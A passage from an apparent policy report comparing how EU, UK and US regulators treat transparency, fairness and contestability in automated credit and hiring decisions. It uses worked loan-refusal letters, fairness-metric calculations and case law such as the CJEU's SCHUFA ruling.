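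An authority and a court thus found an explanation inadequate, a city council found the same explanation adequate, and an expert wanted far more than any of them had specified. This is close to a like-for-like comparison, though the council was enforcing a judgment rather than deciding the complaint afresh. Because the disagreement arose within one country, a comparison of national authorities would have missed it.

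The CJEU held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. She has to understand which of her data the agency used, so that she can contest the decision. The agency cannot simply send her a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also cannot refuse to explain the calculation because it is too complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency's actual assessment differed from the one it sent her, it must explain the difference.

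The CJEU requires trade secret claims to be decided case by case. A company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a member state to decide the outcome in advance.

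### How far the ruling narrows national differences

The ruling removes some of the widest differences between countries. An authority can no longer accept a bare claim of trade secrecy or treat a formula as a complete explanation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had once excluded credit-scoring systems from the right of access, according to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL 2024). That decision predated the GDPR, so some of the difference came from the older law.

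An earlier CJEU ruling, SCHUFA, had also widened the law's reach. Under that ruling, a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A lender and a credit agency can therefore no longer each avoid the duty by claiming that the other made the decision. Authorities still have to judge in each case how strongly the lender relied on the score.

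Regulators may also disagree about how personal an explanation must be. Twelve days after the 2025 ruling, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) warned the trade association for financial service providers in a letter that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that each answer must deal with the individual case. This is a reasonable reading of "actually applied", but a more lenient authority might accept a good general description with a list of the applicant's data. The CJEU said that a national court could find the comparison with different data sufficient, but did not make it compulsory.

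Authorities can also diverge when they apply the procedure for trade secrets. Under Austria's old provision, companies could fairly well predict the outcome, but the CJEU replaced it with case-by-case balancing. So two authorities might now follow the same procedure and let applicants see different amounts of information.

An Austrian court soon applied the ruling in a separate dispute, over a complaint made in December 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that a credit agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed to hold no specific score for the complainant. Scores indicating "very good creditworthiness" emerged only during the proceedings. In May 2025 the court rejected the agency's claim of trade secrecy, partly because the agency had repeatedly failed to hand over the supposedly secret information, and gave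 it four weeks to provide a proper explanation. This decision and the authority's letter both come from Austria, so they are weak evidence of what authorities elsewhere will do.

The largest recent penalty involving transparency in automated decisions came from the Netherlands. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes an October 2026 decision that followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority found that Uber had suspended or removed drivers' accounts automatically and had not told drivers enough about it. The summary does not divide the fine between these two violations. Uber has appealed.

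British courts may take the 2025 ruling into account, but it does not bind them because the CJEU gave it after Britain had left the EU. The ICO's draft reaches a similar result, but it makes giving individual reasons a separate duty that firms must meet without waiting for a request, whereas CK had to rely on her right of access.

### A refusal letter that passes one test and fails another

Suppose the bank's model gives each loan application a score out of 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. The self-employed applicant scores 58 and receives this letter:

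> We use an automated system to decide on loan applications. It bases its decision on your repayment record, your existing debts, the level and steadiness of your income, and how long you have been in your current work. Your score was below the 60 points we require, so we cannot offer you a loan. You may challenge this decision and ask a member of staff to review it.

The bank printed the same description on its application form, so it has disclosed the automated system and given most of what the ICO expects in a general explanation. It could improve the description by saying why each kind of information matters.

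But the letter does not explain the applicant's individual result. She cannot tell which factors lowered her score or which months of income the bank used. The letter would also be inadequate in the United States, where a low score is not a sufficient reason. It does not meet the standard in the CJEU's ruling either, because it does not show how the system used her data to reach its result.

To write a better letter, the bank has to decide which factors mattered most. The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods. The bank can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The table uses invented figures to show both.

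| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 30 | 21 | 24 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| Level of income | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Steadiness of income | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Time in present work | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 58 | 60 | 67 |

Compared with people near the pass mark, she lost the most points on her level of income (6), then on its steadiness (5). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on steadiness (9), then on time in her current work (5). Two honest banks with identical models could therefore give her different main reasons, and both letters would comply with American law.

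The bank could avoid ranking the factors by telling her what would have changed the result. If steadier earnings had given her 8 points for steadiness instead of 2, she would have scored 64 and received the loan. The bank could add that it used her bank statements for the 12 months to September. That letter would probably satisfy the ICO and the CJEU. But a higher income might also have got her the loan, so the bank would still be choosing which of several true answers to give.

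No version of the letter would meet the duty to provide technical documentation. A regulator would need the test results and access to the system to determine whether the five factors predict repayment, or whether the model works as the bank describes.

### Which of these duties conflict

The bank can meet most of the differing requirements together. It can label its chatbot, describe the model on its application form, send every refused applicant specific reasons and keep a technical file for regulators. If it always discloses AI, it doesn't have to work out whether the CMA's condition applies. If it also lends in the United States, it can meet the 30-day deadline by including the reasons in the original refusal letter. Its main burden is record-keeping, since the ICO's draft says firms should use systems with an audit trail of the key points in each decision.

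The bank can be both brief and complete if it writes different documents for different readers. CK's expert wanted a formula and a year of scores, while the ICO advises firms not to give people overly technical explanations. A company can send the applicant a short explanation and give the formula to an authority that needs to check it.

Separate documents cannot solve the problem of transparency in fraud detection, because the person with the best claim to the information may also be the one most able to misuse it. If a bank explains exactly which pattern of payments made it suspicious, an honest applicant can correct a mistake, but a dishonest one learns what to avoid. Legislators have settled the most extreme case by making it an offence for a British bank to tip off a customer it has reported for suspected money laundering. In ordinary fraud cases, regulators have to decide how much detail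 is safe to disclose, and they may decide differently.

The bank owes the applicant an explanation even if its contract with the supplier protects the model's workings as a trade secret and forbids the bank to reveal them. In the EU, the bank can submit the disputed details to an authority. In either jurisdiction, it would do better to secure the right to explain the model's decisions before buying the model.

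Regulators can also agree on a duty and disagree about whether a particular text meets it, as the authorities did over WhatsApp's privacy notice. If one regulator finds the bank's letter too vague and another finds it too technical, the bank may be able to satisfy both with a short letter and a link to the details. But if one accepts a comparison with different data as a sufficient explanation and the other requires a ranking of every factor, the bank will have to follow the stricter one or write a different letter for each country.

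## What regulators mean by fairness in AI

Fairness requirements are harder to reconcile than transparency requirements. A bank can usually meet two transparency requirements by writing another document, but a change that helps its lending model pass one fairness test can make it fail another. The DRCF published an article on fairness in 2024, after its four members had discussed the subject with the EHRC. In it, the DRCF acknowledges that fairness sometimes means giving people the same outcome and sometimes means treating them the same way even if their outcomes differ.

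### How British regulators read the word

According to the ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023), an organisation should use personal data only in ways people would reasonably expect, and must not cause them unjustified adverse effects. A bank that scored loan applicants on their holiday photographs could therefore act unfairly even if the photographs predicted repayment well and the model treated men and women alike. The ICO also considers it unfair to keep data longer than necessary, which can happen without affecting any loan decision.

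Under the same guidance, any use of personal data in AI that leads to unjust discrimination breaches the data protection principle of fairness. If the EHRC is right that the bank's model discriminates against women, the ICO should in theory find a breach too, so the two have less room to disagree than their separate statutes suggest. The ICO could still clear the model if it saw weaker evidence or thought the effect was justified. It expects to work with other regulators on that question, and it refers organisations to the EHRC for their duties under the Equality Act. Its guidance dates from March 2023 and is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act.

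For the FCA, fairness mostly concerns customers' outcomes. The DRCF article cites the Consumer Duty, under which firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. Refusing a loan can be a good outcome if the applicant could never have repaid it. The Financial Ombudsman Service applies its own "fair and reasonable" test to complaints about the same firms.

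The CMA uses "fairness" partly to protect competitors. One of its principles for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products, is "Fair Dealing", under which it warns against anti-competitive conduct. A comparison site whose AI ranked its owner's loans above cheaper ones from rivals could breach this principle without discriminating against any group of borrowers. The CMA also enforces the law on unfair contract terms, so it applies more than one meaning of fairness.

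Ofcom has no direct power to regulate fairness in AI. It has a voluntary framework for broadband, phone and pay-TV companies, which is largely about whether services work as promised. It has also studied personalised pricing, in which an algorithm sets a different price for each customer. This can benefit some customers, but most participants in the research thought it unfair. A regulator that gave more weight to people's expectations would probably object to personalised pricing sooner than one that added up what customers paid.

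The EHRC starts from the Equality Act, which protects people from discrimination on nine grounds, including sex, race and disability. The Act forbids a bank to treat a woman worse because she is a woman. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where a practice looks neutral but puts women at a particular disadvantage, unless the bank can show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The rule on indirect discrimination is the part of the Act most likely to matter for a lending model.

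The readings described so far complement each other more than they conflict. A careful bank could use only the data its customers expect it to use, lend only what they can afford to repay, compete honestly and check its model for discrimination. Most of the differences also count as justified variation, because Parliament gave the regulators different jobs. The harder disagreements arise in measuring whether a model discriminates.

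### One loan model and three tests

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 loan applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 600 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 400 would. In both groups, the bank's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and would repay | 480 of 600 | 320 of 400 |
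| Approved, and would not repay | 80 of 400 | 120 of 600 |
| Total approved | 560 of 1,000 | 440 of 1,000 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 86% | 73% |

The model passes a test of equal error rates because, in both groups, it refuses 20% of applicants who would repay and approves 20% of those who would not.

The same model fails the four-fifths screen, which flags a result when one group's approval rate is less than 80% of the other's. Group B's rate is 44% and group A's is 56%, a ratio of 0.79. The screen comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four American federal agencies adopted in 1978, as NT Lakis notes. The agencies meant it as a first sign that a hiring test needed a closer look, and an employer could still justify a test that failed. The guidelines don't cover lending, and British equality law has no such threshold.

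The model also fails a test that requires approved applicants in both groups to repay at the same rate. In group A, 14% of approved applicants would default, compared with 27% in group B.

Each test addresses a different concern. A reliable borrower in group B who wants the same chance of a loan as a reliable borrower in group A cares about error rates. A campaigner who sees that fewer people in group B get loans will compare approval rates. A supervisor worried about unaffordable lending may look first at repayment, since 120 of the 440 borrowers in group B would have trouble repaying.

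The regulators will also find some tests easier to run than others. The bank can calculate approval rates from its own records as soon as it makes its decisions, provided it knows who belongs to which group. It can measure repayment only after the loans have been running for some time. Error rates are the hardest to measure, because nobody knows whether the people the bank refused would have repaid. A regulator with little time and data may therefore use the four-fifths screen, even if it defines fairness differently.

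### Why adjusting the model does not help

Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of those repayers whom the model approves, and *f* the share of non-repayers whom it approves. The group's approval rate is

pt + (1 − p)f.

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the gap between the two approval rates is the difference in *p* multiplied by (t − f). In the example, the gap is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the difference between 56% and 44%. When repayment rates differ, the gap disappears only if *t* equals *f*. A model like that approves good and bad risks equally often, so it is useless to the bank.

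Equal error rates also conflict with equal repayment. Among approved applicants, the number of repayers for each non-repayer is

(p ÷ (1 − p)) × (t ÷ f).

This gives 1.5 × 4 = 6 in group A and 0.67 × 4 = 2.7 in group B. If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, a lender that approves some repayers can make the two results equal only by approving no non-repayers.

The bank could try several ways round the problem.

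| Version of the model | Repayers approved (A, B) | Non-repayers approved (A, B) | Ratio of approval rates | Repayment among approved (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 0.79 | 86%, 73% |
| Worse at spotting defaulters | 80%, 80% | 25%, 25% | 0.81 | 83%, 68% |
| Higher pass mark for group B | 80%, 60% | 20%, 7% | 0.50 | 86%, 86% |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0.67 | 100%, 100% |

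The bank can pass the four-fifths screen by making its model less accurate. Error rates stay equal, but the bank lends to 50 more people who will default, 30 of them in group B. Raising the pass mark for group B equalises repayment, but the bank then refuses 40% of that group's reliable borrowers and the approval ratio drops to 0.50.

Even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would fail the four-fifths screen, since 400 is two-thirds of 600. No version of the model can pass all three tests with these two groups. If the repayment rates were closer, at 60% and 50%, perfect prediction would give a ratio of 0.83 and pass all three tests, but no lender can predict perfectly.

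The bank could also keep the model and approve eight more people from group B, which would raise the ratio to exactly 0.80 and hardly change the error rates. So the original model only narrowly fails the screen, and a regulator that treated 0.79 as proof of discrimination would be reading too much into it. But if the groups were men and women, lowering the pass mark only for women would mean judging applicants by their sex, which British and American laws generally forbid.

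The calculation takes the repayment rates of 60% and 40% as given, though they may have causes that a regulator should question. For example, people in group B may have defaulted more often because earlier lenders charged them more. The ICO (2023) warns about this sort of problem in an annex to its AI guidance, which says that a model's target may be a proxy for a protected characteristic, or that developers may measure it less accurately for some groups. An equality regulator may see the lower repayment rate as part of the problem, while a bank supervisor sees it as a fact about risk.

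The same annex says that measures of algorithmic fairness are not always mathematically compatible, and the ICO doesn't prescribe one. It asks organisations to choose a measure that suits their purpose and to record their reasons and the trade-offs. Two banks could follow this advice faithfully, choose different measures and treat the same applicant differently.

The ICO's description of equalised odds could also mislead a bank. In the annex's loan example, equality of opportunity means that people who will repay have the same chance of a correct prediction in each group. The annex describes equalised odds as a stricter test, which also requires that they have the same chance of an incorrect prediction. But the second requirement follows from the first, since a model that approves 80% of repayers must refuse the other 20%. The usual definition instead adds equal approval rates among people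 who will not repay. A bank that followed the annex literally could approve 20% of non-repayers in one group and 50% in the other and believe it had passed the test.

The ICO holds that a system can pass a statistical test and still be unfair. Its example is a private company that runs live facial recognition in a public place without the necessary safeguards. The system may be equally accurate for every group and still be unlawful, because data protection law also covers whether the company should have collected the facial data at all. The annex adds that a system that only approves or declines loans may ignore their terms, and a vulnerable borrower who gets a loan on punitive terms may be worse off. Most statistical tests also compare one characteristic at a time, so they can miss a model that treats women and ethnic minorities acceptably on average but treats ethnic minority women badly.

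### The American split over disparate impact

Authorities in the United States disagree about whether an unintended unequal result, which lawyers call disparate impact, can be unlawful. Rouzer (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the traditional ban covers lending policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means deliberately treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. The distinction matters for AI because a model has no intentions, and its developers may not know that one of its variables disadvantages a particular group.

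Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order against it. In lending, the main change came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Its new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026 and removes the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

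The retreat went further in employment on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the federal government on the law, concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional, including the Uniform Guidelines and their four-fifths screen. The Justice Department says employers need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. It says a person who challenges the practice must prove that it directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer with less unequal results. Someone rejected by a hiring algorithm would normally need access to the employer's data to find such an alternative.

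The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced on 7 August that it would no longer pursue claims based on disparate impact or "unfair discrimination". In 2022 it had charged the car dealer Passport Automotive with unfair practices for making Black and Latino customers pay more for finance, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC abandons disparate impact as a basis for Section 5 claims*. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the commission has now rejected its earlier view that the ban on unfair practices covers discrimination. The statute had not changed in those four years, so one of the commission's two readings must be wrong. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* reports that the commission still intends to pursue deliberate discrimination in lending.

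The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argues that disparate-impact liability pushes businesses to avoid it by making decisions based on race. The loan example partly supports this, since the quickest way for the bank to reach 0.80 is to pick eight more people because they belong to group B. But failing the screen has never decided a case on its own. Under the employment statute, an employer can defend a practice that has unequal effects by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A bank would similarly have to explain why its model needed the variables that caused the gap.

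Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the traditional approach on those grounds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would miss most of these cases. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the threat of a lawsuit leads employers to check their tests more carefully or to quietly hire by quota. The answer probably depends on how easily an employer with a good justification can win in court.

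The federal retreat has not removed disparate impact from American law. In employment, Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so agencies can withdraw their guidelines but not the legal standard. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) adds that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Without the guidelines, employers may even lose an accepted method of proving that an employment test was justified.

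The CFPB now maintains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself does not cover unintended effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues in its complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), that this contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. The alliance sued in May with another non-profit and two private companies. One of the companies provides statistical analysis to banks and the other develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Both presumably stand to lose business if lenders stop testing their models. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed a second suit on 29 October.

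States can also go further than federal agencies. The FTC's policy statement does not preempt state or local law. Massachusetts had already acted in July 2025, when it settled with Earnest, a student loan company that used AI models to decide who got a loan and on what terms (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

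One of Earnest's models used the average default rate at the applicant's college, so a reliable borrower could lose points because other people who had studied there had defaulted. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. It also alleged that Earnest had trained the models on arbitrary human decisions, rejected some applicants automatically because of their immigration status, and sent applicants inaccurate explanations of why it had refused them.

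Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, drop the college variable and the immigration rule, write policies for its use of AI, and report regularly to the attorney general. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the allegations were true or whether the college variable was adequately justified. The state relied on federal and state law, but if it brought a similar case now, it would probably have to base its claim about unintended effects mainly on state law.

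By late 2026, a lender whose model had an approval ratio of 0.79 faced little risk from the CFPB or the FTC unless there was evidence of intent to discriminate. Massachusetts might still ask whether the lender had tested the model and could justify its variables. The CFPB rule was being challenged in court, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether judges will accept the bureau's reading. By October, the EEOC had sent its withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review and planned for it to take effect in January 2027, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

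A ruling against the CFPB would restore some agreement about lending, but it would not require federal agencies to bring cases. A ruling in the CFPB's favour would not stop states from enforcing their own laws.

### Two reviews of the same hiring algorithms

Regulators who agree about fairness can also reach different results when one finds breaches that another overlooks. The audit of New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, comes unusually close to separating differences in finding breaches from differences in interpreting the rules.

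The law requires a yearly bias audit, in which an independent auditor divides the tool's selection rate for each group by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths screen. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.79 would have to publish the figure but could keep using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection therefore has to decide only whether the employer has met the law's audit and notice requirements, not whether the tool is fair.

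The department found one case of non-compliance in the 32 companies' published audits, while the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly.

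The best explanation for the gap is that the city looked less carefully than the auditors, since both applied the same law to the same companies. DLA Piper reports that the city had a formal workbook for these reviews but did not use it, and that it did not consult its own technology office. The city later agreed to strengthen its reviews and use that office's expertise. If it had thought the auditors had misread the law, it would more likely have defended its own reading.

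Differences in interpretation could still explain some of the gap. Anybody can check whether a company has posted an audit on its website, but two competent officials might disagree about whether the auditor was independent enough or the data suitable. Published accounts do not separate the 17 potential violations into these categories, so it is unknown how many required judgement.

The count also refers to violations, and one company can commit several, so the ratio of 17 to one is weak evidence of how many employers broke the law. If the 17 violations involved 17 different companies, including the one the city had caught, the two reviews would disagree about 16 of the 32 companies, or 50%. If they involved only five companies, including that one, the reviews would disagree about four, or 13%.

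The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

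The city accepted ten of the auditors' thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations the auditors had found, so nobody has established how many of them broke the law.

Both reviews also started from companies that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as having published a bias audit. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and the employer first decides whether it does. Neither count would include an employer that wrongly decided its tool was not covered and so published no audit.

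## What regulators mean by contestability in AI

Contestability has five parts: a person has to know that a system made or influenced the decision, receive reasons, reach a human with the power to change the result, appeal to somebody outside the organisation, and obtain a remedy if she is right. An employer that wrongly decides New York's law does not cover its hiring tool will probably not tell candidates about the tool, so they may not know there is anything to challenge. The rejected loan applicant could have the first four parts and still get neither a loan nor compensation.

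Most laws guarantee only some of these parts. The GDPR entries in the table describe decisions in which no human was meaningfully involved.

| Regime | Knowledge of the system | Reasons | Human with power to change the result | Outside appeal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Data protection authority or court | Orders from either, compensation from a court |
| UK GDPR | Yes | Yes | Yes | ICO or court | Orders from either, compensation from a court |
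| UK financial complaints rules | No | In the bank's reply to a complaint | Through the bank's complaints team | Financial Ombudsman Service | Compensation or an order to put things right |
| Equality Act 2010 | No | No | No | County court | Damages, a declaration or an injunction |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Under a separate duty, from December 2027 | Yes | No | Complaint to an authority, which need not decide her case | None specified |

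### Article 22 of the GDPR

The idea of limiting automated decisions is older than the GDPR. Rijo traces it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing people's behaviour solely by automated processing. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and are made without meaningful human involvement. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

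An organisation may take such a decision only if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. When it relies on a national law, that law has to provide the safeguards, so they can differ between countries even if every authority interprets Article 22 the same way.

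Authorities also have to decide how much human involvement is enough. Their joint guidelines from 2017 require it to be meaningful and "not a token review". Suppose a loan officer looks at every application the model recommends refusing, spends 20 seconds on each and overturns one refusal in 200. Article 22 applies, and the applicant can demand a proper review, only if the authority considers the officer's review a token one. A small disagreement between authorities about that review therefore determines whether the applicant has all the rights in Article 22 or none.

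An outside appeal can also come too late to help. According to the EDPB, the incidents in the Dutch case against Uber occurred between 2018 and 2022, but the Dutch authority didn't announce its fine until October 2026. Uber has stopped the violations. But a GDPR fine goes to the state, so drivers who lost income while Uber blocked their accounts have to seek compensation separately.

### The British replacement

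In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. An organisation can now take a significant decision automatically without meeting one of the three exceptions, unless it uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must still tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The ICO describes the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards", quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026).

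This change matters less for the loan applicant than for organisations that fitted none of the old law's exceptions. Under that law, a bank could often argue that it needed an automated decision to enter into a loan contract, and it then had to offer most of the same safeguards.

The difference also matters for people who never complain. Article 22 is a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, as the CJEU confirmed in its SCHUFA ruling, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. An EU authority can therefore act against an organisation simply for making automated decisions without a permitted ground. A right to challenge a decision, by contrast, mostly helps the people who use it, though the ICO can still act if an organisation fails to offer the safeguards.

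The new articles are not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*), so the old law governs a refusal dated 4 February. The new articles are in force, but the ICO's guidance on them is still a draft, although its consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). The ICO will withdraw its previous guidance only when it has finished the new version. Until then, the final guidance available to a bank covers an article that Parliament has replaced.

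A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions and powers on 30 September, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It publishes as the Information Commission's Office, which has the same initials.

### SCHUFA and the company behind the score

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, which makes it harder to say who took the decision. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lenders took the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to order SCHUFA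 to do more, so OQ took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the CJEU.

If SCHUFA had been right, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. The agency would not have owed one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how the agency had produced the score. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* sets out this part of the court's reasoning. The CJEU closed the gap with its "draws strongly" test, under which the score can count as the decision. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low.

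A credit agency in that position needs its own exception from the ban and must offer its own safeguards. It will struggle to rely on the exception for contracts because it is not a party to the loan. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

The applicant may have to contact both the lender and the agency. The lender remains responsible for any automated decision it takes, and its loan officer can grant the loan but may not know why the score is low. A reviewer at the agency can correct the score but cannot grant the loan.

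According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU took its description of how lenders used the scores from the German court. The CJEU set no percentage for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. Suppose an agency sells the same scores to two banks. One refuses 98% of applicants who score below 40. The other has loan officers study each file and refuses 60% of applicants in that range. The first bank almost certainly draws strongly on the score, but two authorities could reasonably disagree about the second. The agency would have to find out how each customer uses its scores to know what duties it has to the people it has scored.

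### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies whether or not a human is involved, so it could help a loan applicant even when a loan officer makes the final decision. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not include human review.

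Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in the amended text that the rules classifying credit scoring as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 86 probably has little or no effect on loans. Even after that date, the Act will apply to private operators of older high-risk systems only if the design of those systems changes significantly. A bank that does not change its current model may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

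Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, about a suspected breach. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to rule on it. Some countries do not yet have an authority that can receive complaints. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states have yet to appoint the authorities they need.

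### One refusal, three routes

The British applicant whose bank refused her with a score of 58 has three main ways to challenge the decision.

| Route | Who decides | Test | Time limits | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | The bank, then the ICO, or a court | Did the bank use her data lawfully and fairly, and offer the safeguards? | The bank must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days | The ICO can order changes or impose a fine, but only a court can award her compensation |
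| Financial complaint | The bank, then the ombudsman | Did the bank treat her fairly and reasonably? | The bank normally has eight weeks to reply, and she then has six months to go to the ombudsman | Compensation or an order to put things right, which binds the bank if she accepts it |
| Equality | The county court | Does the model put women, including her, at a particular disadvantage without justification? | She normally has six months from the refusal to start a claim | Damages, a declaration or an injunction |

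The 30-day limit comes from a duty that took effect in June, according to the ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026). The bank must also investigate the complaint and tell her the outcome. If it has offered no human review, complaining is the best way to get one. Otherwise the ICO will mainly ask whether the bank had accurate data, used them fairly and explained the decision.

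She can use the ombudsman for free, and it can consider her circumstances as a whole, though the government plans to narrow the test it applies. The ombudsman will not normally decide whether she was a good risk, since banks may choose whom to lend to. But if the model treated seasonal invoices as a sign of unreliable income, the ombudsman could find that the bank had not considered her application fairly and tell it to reconsider.

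A discrimination claim requires evidence about other applicants. If the bank approved 56% of men and 44% of women, she would have good initial evidence. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), which concerned a promotion test that older and ethnic minority candidates passed less often, the Supreme Court held that claimants need not prove the reason for such a difference. This helps people challenge models whose workings nobody fully understands. The bank could still win by showing that its model was a proportionate way to predict repayment. If it loses but did not intend to discriminate, the court must consider other remedies before it awards damages.

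The time limits are awkward for someone who wants to try the cheapest route first. Suppose the bank refuses her on 1 March and she complains on 10 March. The bank has until 5 May to give its final reply, and if it takes that long, she has until early November to go to the ombudsman. But the normal deadline for starting a discrimination claim is 31 August, which may come before the ombudsman decides. A court can accept a late claim if it considers that just and equitable, but she cannot count on it.

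The three routes can give opposite answers, and all three could be right. The ICO might find no breach because a loan officer properly reviewed the score and the bank explained it well. The ombudsman might uphold her complaint because the bank misunderstood her income. The county court might reject her claim because steady income does predict repayment.

Two bodies can contradict each other when they have to answer the same question. The ICO regards unjust discrimination as a breach of data protection law, so it could object to a model that the county court considers justified. A county court judgment does not bind courts in later cases, so the bank could also win against one applicant and lose against another over the same model.

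A customer who accepts an ombudsman's award cannot go to court for more money over the same complaint, as the Court of Appeal held in *Clark v In Focus* (2014). A discrimination claim might count as a separate matter, but the applicant would be wise to get advice before accepting a small award. None of the routes is likely to get her the loan, unless it prompts the bank to reconsider her application.

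### Regulators that do not decide individual complaints

Many British regulators with a role in AI do not settle individual disputes. The FCA uses complaints to learn about firms but leaves the disputes to the ombudsman. The CMA does not obtain refunds for individual consumers, and Ofcom does not rule on individual complaints about online content. The EHRC can support a legal claim, as it did for the Uber Eats driver, but cannot decide it. These limits let regulators concentrate on problems that affect many people, and some sectors have an ombudsman to settle individual disputes.

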